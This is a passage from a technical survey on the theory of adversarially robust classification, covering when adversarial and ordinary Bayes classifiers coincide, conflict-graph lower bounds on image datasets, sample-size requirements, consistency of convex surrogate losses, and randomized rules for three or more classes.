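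In these examples, the more accurate choice can also do better against an attacker weaker than the one it was designed for. Suppose the classifier in the certain-class example was designed for ε = 0.15, but the actual attacker can move points by only 0.05. Labelling everything 1 still has a risk of 0.10. Labelling the free interval 0 makes the class 0 points between −0.05 and 0.05 safe and lowers the risk to 0.08. In the jump example, a cut at 0.2 has a risk of 0.325 against this weaker attacker, compared with 0.2875 for the cut at 0.

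Exact ties may be rare, but rules with nearly equal adversarial risk can also differ greatly in accuracy. In the straight-line example at ε = 0.23, just past the tie, the only optimal rule labels everything 1 and has an adversarial risk of 0.333. The cut at 0.41 has an adversarial risk of 0.336. Choosing the optimal rule over this cut lowers the error rate under attack by only 0.003 but raises the error rate without an attack by 0.11.

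## When the adversarial optimum is the ordinary Bayes rule

When several rules are tied, choosing the most accurate one removes the whole tradeoff only if one of them is also a Bayes classifier, as the cut at 0 was in the jump example. Such a rule exists when there are no data near the boundary, and sometimes when the classes are mirror images across it. Some researchers instead redefine the loss so that a Bayes classifier always minimises it.

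### Classes more than 2ε apart

Suppose every class 0 point is more than 2ε from every class 1 point. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a rule that gives each input the label of the class whose data are nearer. If an attacker moves a class 1 point by at most ε, the point is still within ε of where it started, which is class 1 data, and more than ε from all class 0 data, so its label remains 1. The same holds for class 0, so the rule makes no errors with or without an attacker.

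Some Bayes classifiers are less safe than this. Suppose class 0 is uniform between 0 and 1, class 1 is uniform between 2 and 3, and the classes have equal weights. Any cut between 1 and 2 has ordinary risk 0. At ε = 0.4, the cuts between 1.4 and 1.6 also have adversarial risk 0, but with a cut at 1.1, an adversary can move the class 0 points above 0.7 across the cut, and these are 15% of the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes more generally that a Bayes classifier can agree with the true label at every data point and still have adversarial examples in the parts of the space without data.

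The classes can overlap, as long as the regions where each is more likely are far enough apart. If some Bayes classifier has no data within ε of its boundary, its adversarial risk equals the Bayes risk, and no classifier can do better. For example, let half of the data lie between −2 and −1 with η = 0.2, and half between 1 and 2 with η = 0.8. The classifier that splits the data at 0 has a risk of 0.2 both without an attack and with one at ε = 0.8.

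Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) call this a margin condition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They prove that every rule that minimises the adversarial risk is a Bayes classifier when the condition holds and ties have probability zero.

### How far apart image classes are

In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

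| Collection | Usual ε in experiments | Closest pair within the training images | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Half the closest training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every row, the usual ε is below the value in the last column, so some rule classifies all the training images correctly under attack. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with different labels in a similar check of 40,000 Tiny ImageNet images. Such duplicates make the distance between the classes zero, but they do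 not create a conflict between accuracy and robustness, because every rule misclassifies one of the two copies with or without an attack.

At the CIFAR-10 value of 0.031, or 8 steps out of 255, even the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison fails on about a quarter of the photographs. The classes in this sample are too well separated for overlap to explain these errors. However, the measurements cover only samples, and a larger sample could contain a closer pair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not prove a perfect rule exists for the underlying distribution. They expect close pairs to be rare, since none appeared between the test and training images.

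Separation is also little help in deciding where the boundary should go for new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the rest of its own class, in which case a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image misclassifies it. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that the measured separation was a poor guide for training on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the best overall accuracy came from corruptions less than a fifth as large as the separation suggested.

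### Classes that mirror each other

The margin condition guarantees agreement, but the two rules can also agree when there are plenty of data at the boundary. Suppose that reflecting class 0 in a point b gives class 1:

p0(b + t) = p1(b − t) for all t.

When the weighted class densities p0 and p1 are mirror images of each other about the Bayes cut b, the classes have equal weights. If label 1 lies to the right of b, the endpoint condition is p1(b + ε) = p0(b − ε), which the symmetry guarantees at every ε. The Bayes cut is therefore always a candidate for the adversarial optimum.

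The Bayes rule may not minimize adversarial risk, even when the classes don't overlap. Let class 1 have density ½e^(−x) to the right of 0, and let class 0 have the mirror image, ½e^x, to the left. The Bayes rule cuts at 0 and makes no ordinary errors, but its adversarial risk is 1 − e^(−ε). A cut at ε has an adversarial risk of (1 − e^(−2ε))/2, which is lower for every positive ε. At ε = 0.5, the two risks are 0.393 and 0.316.

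The endpoint condition holds at 0 because the risk has a local maximum there. As the cut moves right, the class 0 points it protects become denser and the class 1 points it exposes become sparser. At ε = 0.5, the better cut misclassifies 19.7% of the data even without an attack, although the Bayes risk is zero.

We can find a sufficient condition for the cut at b by shifting each class towards the other by ε. The matching conditions described earlier require the shifted class 1 to be at least as dense as the shifted class 0 everywhere to the right of b. With mirror symmetry, this becomes

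p1(b + ε + s) ≥ p1(b + ε − s) for all s > 0.

At any given distance from b + ε, class 1 must be at least as dense on the right as on the left. If the density of class 1 is symmetric about a centre m and never increases with distance from m, this holds whenever b + ε is at most m. The cut is then optimal for every ε up to half the distance between the two class centres.

Normal classes with equal weights and equal variances have this shape. Frank compares the candidate rules for them and finds the same limit, ε = (μ1 − μ0)/2. Up to that radius, the threshold midway between the means minimises both the standard and the adversarial risk.

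For any mirror-symmetric pair, the adversarial risk of the cut is twice the class 1 mass below b + ε. This exceeds 1/2, the risk of a constant rule, once more than half of class 1 lies below b + ε. The Bayes cut therefore can't be optimal when ε is larger than the distance from b to the median of class 1. In the jump example, that distance is 1/3, and the constant rules become optimal at exactly ε = 1/3. The condition based on shifts fails in this example because the data end at 1, even though the Bayes cut is optimal for smaller ε, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

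### A test for small attacks

For smooth densities on the line, García Trillos and Murray showed that a Bayes cut b initially moves at a speed proportional to ρ′(b) as ε grows from zero, so it can remain optimal only if ρ′(b) = 0. In higher dimensions, the boundary can remain optimal only if the slope of ρ across it cancels the curvature term.

Normal classes with equal variances pass the test only if their weights are equal, because unequal weights move the Bayes cut away from the midpoint to a point where ρ has a nonzero slope. In the earlier straight-line example, ρ decreases from left to right at the Bayes cut, so the boundary moves right by ε/3.

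Passing the test rules out only movement proportional to ε. Suppose the data are uniform between −1 and 1, and η(x) = 1/2 + x/4 + x²/8. The Bayes cut is at 0 and ρ is flat, but the endpoint condition gives a cut at −1 + √(1 − ε²), or about −ε²/2. At ε = 0.1, the boundary moves by only about 0.005. For continuous densities, the cut stays exactly where it is over a range of ε only if p1(b + t) = p0(b − t) for every t in that range, which is a form of mirror symmetry around the cut.

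### Normal classes in many dimensions

With several features, the attack can also change how much weight the optimal rule gives each feature. Suppose the classes are equally likely and normally distributed, with means −μ and μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 where wᵀx > 0, with w = Σ⁻¹μ.

An attacker can shift all of class 1 by −z and all of class 0 by z, where z has length at most ε in the chosen norm. The new means are −(μ − z) and μ − z. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the best shift z* minimises

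(μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z),

which is the squared distance from the origin to the shifted mean, measured relative to the spread of the data. If the attacker can't make the classes identical, the optimal rule uses the weights w* = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*). Its adversarial risk is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the square root of this minimum.

No other attack does better against this rule, because the shift z* moves every point as far towards the boundary as any attack could. The allowed shifts form a convex set and z* is the best of them, so no allowed z gives a larger value of w*ᵀz. The rule is also a Bayes classifier for the shifted data, so the matching conditions hold and the rule is optimal among all rules, including nonlinear ones.

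Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the rule, so the adversarial and ordinary optima coincide exactly when z* is a multiple of μ. They always coincide for spherical classes under a Euclidean attack, because the best shift points from one mean to the other. Bhagoji and colleagues note that they also coincide when the set the attacker can reach has the same shape as the surfaces of equal density.

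An ℓ∞ attack can change each feature independently by up to ε. If Σ is the identity matrix, the attacker's best shift moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by up to ε, stopping at zero. With μ = (1, 0.1) and ε = 0.2, the best shift is z* = (0.2, 0.1), so the weights change from (1, 0.1) to (0.8, 0). The second feature helps when there is no attack, but its weight becomes zero because the attacker can erase its signal.

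Dropping one weak feature makes little difference, but dropping many can matter a lot. The table compares that example with one that has 100 independent weak features, each with mean 0.1.

| Features | Rule | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | Bayes | 0.157 | 0.216 |
| One strong, one weak | Strong feature only | 0.159 | 0.212 |
| One strong, 100 weak | Bayes | 0.079 | 0.556 |
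| One strong, 100 weak | Strong feature only | 0.159 | 0.212 |

With 100 weak features, the Bayes classifier does worse under attack than a coin toss. The robust rule doubles the ordinary risk because it does not use information that is useful when there is no attack.

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, worked out exactly when the rules agree under an ℓ∞ attack with equal class weights. There must be a number c, at least as large as ε, such that

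- μ_i equals c or −c, with the same sign as the Bayes weight, for every feature that the Bayes classifier uses;
- μ_i lies between −c and c for every feature with a Bayes weight of zero.

For uncorrelated features, this means all the nonzero means must have the same size. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry very unlikely in practice. But they show that, for small enough ε, the adversarial optimum raises the ordinary risk by at most a constant times ε², where the constant depends on μ and Σ. In the example with 100 weak features, their bound holds only for ε up to about 0.09, so the large loss at ε = 0.2 does not contradict it.

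### Unequal class weights

A Euclidean attack on spherical classes keeps the direction of the optimal boundary, but its position stays the same only if the classes have equal weights. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied classes with means −μ and μ, covariance I, and a share π of class 1. For ε below ‖μ‖, the optimal rule assigns label 1 where

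xᵀμ (1 − ε/‖μ‖) > ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

When π = 1/2, the right side is zero and ε has no effect on the rule. Otherwise, the boundary moves towards the rarer class, as in the one-dimensional case.

Dobriban and colleagues plot an example with ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The formula gives the following cuts, measured from the origin in the direction of μ.

| Rule | Position of the cut | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
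|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| Adversarial Bayes | 1.39 | 0.137 | 0.186 |

Labelling everything 0 has a risk of 0.2, so under attack the Bayes classifier does worse than ignoring the input.

A more flexible classifier can't resolve this conflict. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for any classifier, some linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to μ has ordinary and adversarial risks that are no higher. Their proof uses the fact that, among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by ε.

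Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that as one class becomes more common, the ordinary risk of the adversarial optimum can rise at first. The Bayes risk falls, because guessing the more common class is right more often. In the earlier one-dimensional example at ε = 0.75, reducing class 1 from half of the data to 30% raises the adversarial optimum's ordinary risk from 0.159 to 0.229 and lowers the Bayes risk from 0.159 to 0.139.

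### Changing what counts as an error

The usual loss keeps the original label even when altering an input changes its true class. Suggala and colleagues avoid this with a reference labelling g, such as the judgement of a person looking at the image. An attack on a classifier f counts only if f agrees with g on the original input and the alteration changes f's label but not g's.

They then minimise the ordinary risk plus λ times the probability of a successful attack of this kind. If g is a Bayes classifier, then for any λ ≥ 0, every rule that minimises this sum is also a Bayes classifier. This is because g has the lowest possible ordinary risk and no successful attacks, so any other minimiser must have the same ordinary risk. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for graph data, with an added penalty for being more robust than the reference.

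This definition requires a reference that labels every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. If the reference is not a Bayes classifier, the tradeoff returns, and a larger λ moves the solution away from the Bayes classifier towards the reference.

Under this definition, points close to the reference boundary also lose protection. In the earlier example of normal classes with means −1 and 1, the usual loss at ε = 0.5 adds 0.150 to the risk of the cut at 0. With that cut as the reference, the new definition adds nothing, even though the attacker can still change the classifier's output for the same points, because every such change also changes the reference label.

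Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, drop the fixed radius instead. Their neighbourhood-preserving classifier follows the Bayes classifier wherever there are data and gives every other location the label it assigns to the nearest data. Its prediction for a data point x stays the same at every location that is closer to x than to any data where the other class is more likely or the classes are tied.

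In the example with data between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, this classifier cuts at 1.5. It protects the point 1 against moves of less than 0.5 to the right, and the point 0 against moves of less than 1. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this protection does not reduce ordinary accuracy. They also prove that no equally accurate rule can protect a strictly larger region around every data point, though one may do so around some.

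However, points near other data get little protection. If the data fill the line and the Bayes cut is at 0, the classifier is guaranteed to keep the label of a point at −0.1 only if the point moves less than 0.05 to the right. The usual loss requires protection up to ε everywhere. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another definition could balance accuracy and robustness better.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) also adapts the radius to the data. Around each data point, it takes the largest ball on which a chosen Bayes classifier's label is constant, and requires any other classifier's label to be constant there too. The chosen Bayes classifier therefore has no adversarial loss beyond its ordinary loss. But the adversarial loss depends on this Bayes classifier, which is unknown in practice, so one can't estimate the loss directly from a sample.

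Probabilistic robustness keeps the perturbation radius but tolerates a small share of harmful perturbations within it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) describes this as often sufficient in practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives the best linear rule under this criterion for the Gaussian model of Dobriban and colleagues, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball.

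In high dimensions, few of these random perturbations move a point far towards the boundary. With 100 features, only about 1% of them move it more than 0.23ε that way. For a linear rule, tolerating 1% of perturbations has the same effect as reducing ε to 0.23ε. In the example with π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, this puts the best cut at about 0.78, much closer to the Bayes cut at 0.69 than to the adversarial cut at 1.39. This cut offers less protection than the adversarial one against an attacker who searches for the few perturbations that work.

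## Whether finite data and convex training losses recover the optimum

The class densities determine the adversarial Bayes classifier, but in practice a learner has only a finite sample from them and usually minimises a smoother loss instead of the error rate. The least adversarial error on the sample is easy to compute, but it can be far below the least adversarial error for the underlying distribution. The smoother loss can also approach its minimum while the attacker still defeats the classifier at every data point.

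### The conflict graph

The earlier graph for finite data connects every two points of opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart, which is close enough for the attacker to move both to the same place. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) calls this the conflict graph.

The points that fail under attack must include at least one end of every edge. A set with this property is called a vertex cover. If the points have different weights, the least adversarial error is the weight of the lightest vertex cover.

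Suppose that ε = 1 and the sample has four points on a line.

| Position | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

Each point conflicts with its neighbours, so the graph is a chain with three edges. Giving up all of class 0 loses a weight of 0.45, and giving up all of class 1 loses 0.55. The lightest cover consists of the two middle points and has a weight of 0.35.

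An optimal rule must then protect the two outer points by assigning label 1 from −1 to 1 and label 0 from 3.5 to 5.5. Its labels between 1 and 3.5 don't affect the adversarial error, so it can still label both middle points correctly and make no errors when there is no attack.

Solving a flow problem finds the lightest cover in a large graph. Flow runs from a source to the class 1 points, along the edges to the class 0 points, and then to a sink. Each point can carry at most its own weight. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest flow equals the weight of the lightest cover. In the example, 0.15 can flow from 0 to 1.5 and 0.20 from 3 to 4.5, for a total of 0.35. The largest flow also describes an optimal attack, since it shows how much mass of each class the attacker should bring together. If all points have the same weight, the problem reduces to pairing as many conflicting points as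 possible.

A classifier that outputs probabilities cannot do better. Let q_v be the lowest probability that it gives to the correct class of point v anywhere in the ball around v. If u and v conflict, their balls share a location, where the two class probabilities add up to 1, so

q_u + q_v ≤ 1.

Bhagoji and colleagues show that for any values of q between 0 and 1 that satisfy these inequalities, some classifier achieves them. Finding the largest average of q is therefore a linear program. With two classes, it always has a solution in which every q is 0 or 1, by the same cutoff argument as for soft labels. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the graph to more classes, with edges that can join more than two points.

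### Values for image datasets

In their 2019 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7. They measured the distance between each pair of images from opposite classes, marked the pairs within 2ε, and found the best matching with a standard routine. Pydi and Jog did the same for classes 3 and 5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | Attack | Least adversarial error on the sample |
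|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 7 | ℓ∞, ε below 0.5 | almost always 0 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, classes 3 and 7 | ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | ℓ∞, ε up to 40/255 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, classes 3 and 5 | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 0 |

The error jumps to 0.5 in the second row because an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Trained networks do much worse. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison fails on about a quarter of the photographs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, although the training images in the ten classes are far enough apart to allow zero error at that radius. The two-class sample in the table allows zero error at five times that radius.

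Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of trained networks. Without an attack, the networks correctly classified 99.9% of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and 97% of the CIFAR-10 images. Under ℓ2 attacks, the networks' errors exceeded the bound, and the gap grew with ε. New data can't explain the gap, because they computed both on the same images. A stronger attack might have found more errors, so the true gaps may be larger. Training failed to converge when ε exceeded 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 classes were the furthest apart.

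### Why a bound from a sample can be too low

On average, the lowest error achievable on a random sample is no higher than the lowest error achievable on the distribution. This is because the best rule for the distribution has the same expected error on the sample as it has overall, and the rule chosen to fit the sample does at least as well on that sample.

In many dimensions, the computed bound can be very far from the true value. Suppose both classes are uniform on the same ten-dimensional unit cube and have equal weights, so no classifier can have an error below 0.5, with or without an attack. If we draw 1,000 points from each class and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.05, two points from opposite classes conflict only if they differ by at most 0.1 in every coordinate. The probability of this is 0.19^10, or about 6 in 100 million. With a million such pairs, the expected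 number of conflicts is only 0.06, so the computed bound is 0 for at least 94% of samples, although the true value is 0.5.

A bound of 0 for an image dataset could be wrong for the same reason. Pydi and Jog consider it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier under very strong attacks, so they also replaced each image with a normal distribution centred on it. When the spread σ of each distribution was half the average distance between images of opposite classes, the bound for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25.

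The higher figure applies to the blurred data, and a rule trained on blurred images could still have a lower error on the original photographs. Much of the figure also comes from the blurring itself. If σ is the standard deviation in each direction, blurring turns two images at the average distance into normal distributions whose centres are two standard deviations apart. Even without an attack, the best classifier confuses these 15.9% of the time.

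### How many data points are enough

If ε is much smaller than the typical distance between sample points, the conflict graph has no edges. The optimal rule for the sample then gives every data point its observed label, including class 1 points far inside the region where class 0 is more likely. The sample must therefore be dense on the scale of ε for this rule to recover the optimum for the distribution.

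Morris and colleagues give a sufficient density. They assume that the data lie in a bounded, connected region of d dimensions and that both class densities stay above a positive constant there, in addition to their earlier conditions on how the densities behave near the Bayes boundary. They measure the sampling error by

δ_n = (log n)^(3/4) / n^(1/2) for d = 2, and δ_n = (log n / n)^(1/d) for d > 2,

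which is roughly how far mass must move to turn the true distribution into the sample. With high probability, the set of sample points that the empirical optimum labels 1 lies

- within C√ε of the Bayes region, if the Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz and δ_n < cε^(3/2);
- within Cε of the Bayes region, if the boundary is smooth and δ_n < cε^(2+κ), for any chosen κ > 0.

These are the same distances as for known densities. The probability of failure is at most of order n^(−a) for any chosen a > 1, with constants that depend on a.

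Ignoring constants, logarithms and κ, the conditions require about ε^(−3d/2) points in the first case and ε^(−2d) in the second. At ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 and one million points in three dimensions, and 10^15 and 10^20 in ten. Morris and colleagues expect about ε^(−d) points to be enough for a smooth boundary, since nearly every ball of radius ε would then contain a data point. They attribute the additional points to their method of proof. For images with thousands of pixels, even ε^(−d) points would be far too many to collect.

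Controlling the average error takes fewer data than controlling the position of the boundary everywhere. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over their class of distributions, the best achievable excess of adversarial risk over the ordinary Bayes risk is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + (the attack term described earlier),

where β measures the smoothness of η and α limits how much of the data has η near 1/2. If the smoothness differs between directions, the first term uses its harmonic mean. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, the attack term is ε^(3/4).

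| Dimension | Sampling term | Sample size at which the terms are equal | The same for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−3/8) | ε^(−2) | 10,000 |
| 10 | n^(−1/8) | ε^(−6) | 10^12 |

Beyond that size, more data barely reduce the total. The classifier that achieves the rate fits polynomials in small cells, as described earlier, rather than minimising the adversarial error on the sample. If data are scarce and η is equally smooth in every direction, the cells are about n^(−1/(2β+d)) wide.

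The guarantee is measured against the ordinary Bayes risk, so as n grows with ε fixed, it levels off at a multiple of the attack term. It therefore doesn't show that the classifier's adversarial risk approaches the minimum for a particular distribution. Zhang and colleagues also find that at some attack strengths, no classifier can achieve the best rates for ordinary and adversarial risk at once.

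### Convex surrogate losses

Neural networks are trained by following the slope of a loss, but the 0-1 loss is flat wherever a small change in the network leaves the labels unchanged. A network therefore outputs a score f(x), which gives label 1 if it is positive and label 0 otherwise, and training minimises a surrogate loss φ. A class 1 point costs φ(f(x)) and a class 0 point costs φ(−f(x)), where φ is continuous, never increases, and tends to 0 for large scores. Two common choices are

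- the hinge loss, φ(s) = max(1 − s, 0);
- the logistic loss, φ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)), which is the two-class form of cross-entropy.

Both are convex. Adversarial training charges the highest loss within the attacker's reach:

R_φ^ε(f) = ∫ max φ(f(x′)) p1(x) dx + ∫ max φ(−f(x′)) p0(x) dx,

where each maximum is over the points x′ within ε of x.

A surrogate loss is consistent for a distribution if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum too. Without an attack, a convex loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when it has a negative slope at 0, as both of these losses do. No convex loss is consistent for every distribution under attack, a result Frank credits to Meunier and colleagues.

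The problem with convex losses arises at points where the classes are equally likely. A score s at such a point has an average loss of ½[φ(s) + φ(−s)], which by convexity is at least φ(0). A score of 0 is therefore optimal, and scores just above and just below 0 are nearly as good, even though they give opposite labels. Without an attack, mixing these labels is harmless because both are equally likely to be correct. With an attack, it makes nearby points vulnerable because an attacker can move them to places where the classifier gives the wrong label.

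### Nearly optimal scores that always fail

In the standard counterexample, two equally weighted classes have the same distribution on a ball of radius ε/2. The score f_n is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n.

From every data point, the attacker can reach the centre and also points away from it. A class 1 point therefore has a worst score of −1/n and a class 0 point has a worst score of 1/n. Both cost φ(−1/n), so

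R_φ^ε(f_n) = φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows.

No score has an adversarial surrogate risk below φ(0). The adversarial surrogate risk is at least the ordinary surrogate risk, which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex and the classes are equally likely at every data point.

The adversarial error, however, is 1 for every n, because only the centre has label 0, as in the earlier ball example. A constant classifier would have an error of only 1/2. Yet with the hinge loss and n = 100, the surrogate risk is 1.01, just above its minimum of 1.

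A continuous score that dips from 1/n to −1/n in a small region around the centre fails in the same way. The argument also works for a ball of radius ε, which is the version Frank gives.

### When convex losses succeed

Frank proved that if the data have densities, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

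The counterexample suggests why uniqueness is necessary. If uniqueness fails, every optimal attack leaves some mass where the attacked classes are equally likely, and some mixture of optimal rules has a higher error. An optimal score can be 0 where the classes are tied. For large n, changing it there to 1/n or −1/n to match the mixture's labels barely raises the surrogate risk. If an optimal attack leaves no tied mass, scores near 0 raise the surrogate risk on almost all of the attacked data, so this construction no longer works.

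For equally weighted normal classes with the same spread, convex losses are thus consistent only when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With unequal weights, they are consistent for every ε, even when the optimal rule is constant.

The earlier jump example shows that even when the Bayes classifier is unique, the adversarial hinge risk can approach its minimum while the adversarial error does not. The data are uniform on [−1, 1], η jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0, and ε = 0.2. A score of −1 below −0.2, 0 from −0.2 to 0.2, and 1 above 0.2 has adversarial hinge risk 0.80. This is the minimum, because the optimal attack produces a distribution with Bayes risk 0.40, and the lowest hinge risk on any distribution is twice its Bayes risk. Now change the score to 1/n at the single point −0.2 and to −1/n on the rest of the middle interval. The hinge risk becomes 0.80 + 0.3/n, which approaches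 the minimum as n grows, but the adversarial error stays at 0.55, above the optimal 0.40.

Inconsistency means only that some nearly optimal scores give bad labels. The theorem does not establish how often training finds such scores. It also covers only data distributions with densities, so it does not apply directly to a finite sample.

For classes more than 2ε apart, Frank proves consistency without assuming densities. Every point that fails under attack costs at least φ(0), so

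R^ε(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f) / φ(0).

When the classes are this far apart, large scores of the right sign bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to 0. An adversarial logistic loss of 0.05, for example, means the adversarial error is at most 0.05/ln 2, or 7.2%. So on image samples whose conflict graph has no edges, the convexity of the loss can't explain why trained networks fail. A network that makes many adversarial errors on such a sample is still far from the minimum surrogate risk.

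Bhagoji and colleagues tested this in 2021 by computing the lowest possible cross-entropy on a sample. The constraints on q are the same as before, but the loss at each point v is now −ln q_v. In the four-point example, the best values of q are 0.7, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The two points above 1/2 are the ones that the optimal 0-1 rule protects. General-purpose solvers were too slow for real datasets, so the team wrote an algorithm that takes tens of seconds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

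Trained networks came closer to the minimum cross-entropy than to the minimum adversarial error. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the surrogate loss accounts for only part of the gap in error, since the networks also missed the minimum cross-entropy. Changing the network architecture helped. At some radii, training on the computed optimal probabilities instead of hard labels also improved results, including on new images.

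### Rates of convergence and other losses

Consistency describes the limit as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but training always stops short of that minimum. A surrogate risk bound limits the excess error of a classifier whose surrogate risk is close to the minimum. For the exponential loss φ(s) = e^(−s) without an attack, a surrogate risk within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees only that the error is within about 0.014 of the Bayes risk. This bound on the excess error is proportional to the square root of the excess surrogate risk, so making the excess surrogate risk 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

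The guarantee is stronger under Massart's noise condition, which requires η to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2. If that distance is 0.2, the excess error is at most 12 times the surrogate excess, so a surrogate excess of 0.0001 means an excess error of at most 0.0012.

Frank's 2025 paper proves bounds of this kind under attack:

- If a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the surrogate excess.
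- For other losses, including convex ones, a bound of this form holds under mild conditions if the data produced by an optimal attack satisfy Massart's condition.
- If a loss is consistent for one particular distribution, there is a bound whose form depends on that distribution.

The second result covers two normal classes with weights 0.7 and 0.3 when ε is at least half the distance between the means, because shifting both classes to the same mean makes η* = 0.3 everywhere. It does not cover the jump example, where the original data satisfy Massart's condition but the optimally attacked data do not. Frank leaves open whether the bounds can be improved.

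The first result raises the question of which losses are consistent for every distribution. Frank and Niles-Weed showed that they are exactly those for which some score, or a limit of scores, has an average loss below φ(0) at a tie. Frank gives two examples:

- the ρ-margin loss, φ(s) = min(1, max(1 − s/ρ, 0)), for a chosen ρ > 0;
- the shifted sigmoid loss, φ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(s−τ)), for a chosen τ > 0.

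Under the ρ-margin loss, a score of 0 has a loss of 1 for both classes. A score of ρ has a loss of 0 for class 1 and 1 for class 0, which averages to 1/2 when the classes are equally likely. In the standard counterexample, the scores f_n therefore have a surrogate risk of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2, so the risk of f_n no longer approaches the minimum.

The ρ-margin loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so a score's adversarial ρ-margin risk is never below its adversarial error. The two are equal for a score that is ρ on an optimal set and −ρ elsewhere, so they have the same minimum. The excess adversarial error of any score is therefore at most its excess adversarial ρ-margin risk.

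Neither loss is convex, which can make training harder. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for all negative s, so its slope there is zero and can't guide the correction of a point that already fails under attack.

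## More than two classes

Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier picks the most likely class at each point, whether there are two classes or, as in digit recognition, ten. Under attack, once there are three or more classes, a classifier that chooses some of its labels at random can have a lower adversarial risk than any classifier with fixed labels.

Number the classes from 1 to K, and let P_i be the distribution of class i, with its weight included. A random rule gives each location x probabilities f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) that add up to 1, and draws a label from them. The attacker knows these probabilities but must move the data point before the draw. It moves a class i point to wherever f_i is lowest within reach, so the adversarial risk is

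Σ_i ∫ (1 − lowest value of f_i within ε of x) dP_i(x).

### Three points that conflict in pairs

Suppose three equally likely points, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the attack is measured in straight-line distance. If ε is at least 0.5, each pair of balls around the points overlaps. The centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each corner, so no location lies in all three balls when ε is between 0.5 and 0.577.

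A fixed labelling protects a point only if it gives that point's label to the whole ball around it. Any two of the balls overlap, and a location in the overlap can have only one label, so the labelling can protect at most one of the three points. The risk is therefore at least 2/3, and labelling everything 1 achieves exactly 2/3.

A random rule can do better by giving each of the two classes probability 1/2 where their balls overlap, and using the label of the ball's own point in the rest of each ball. The attacker can then reduce the probability of a correct answer to 1/2 but no further, so the risk is 1/2.

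No randomized rule improves on this. As in the two-class conflict graph, the worst-case probabilities of a correct answer at two conflicting points sum to at most 1. Adding this inequality over the three pairs shows that the average over the three points is at most 1/2. The matching attack moves half of each point's mass to each of its two overlaps, so that each overlap contains equal mass from two classes.

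Once ε reaches 0.577, the attacker can move all three points to the centre. The probabilities of the three labels there add up to 1, so the risk is at least 2/3 and choosing labels at random no longer helps.

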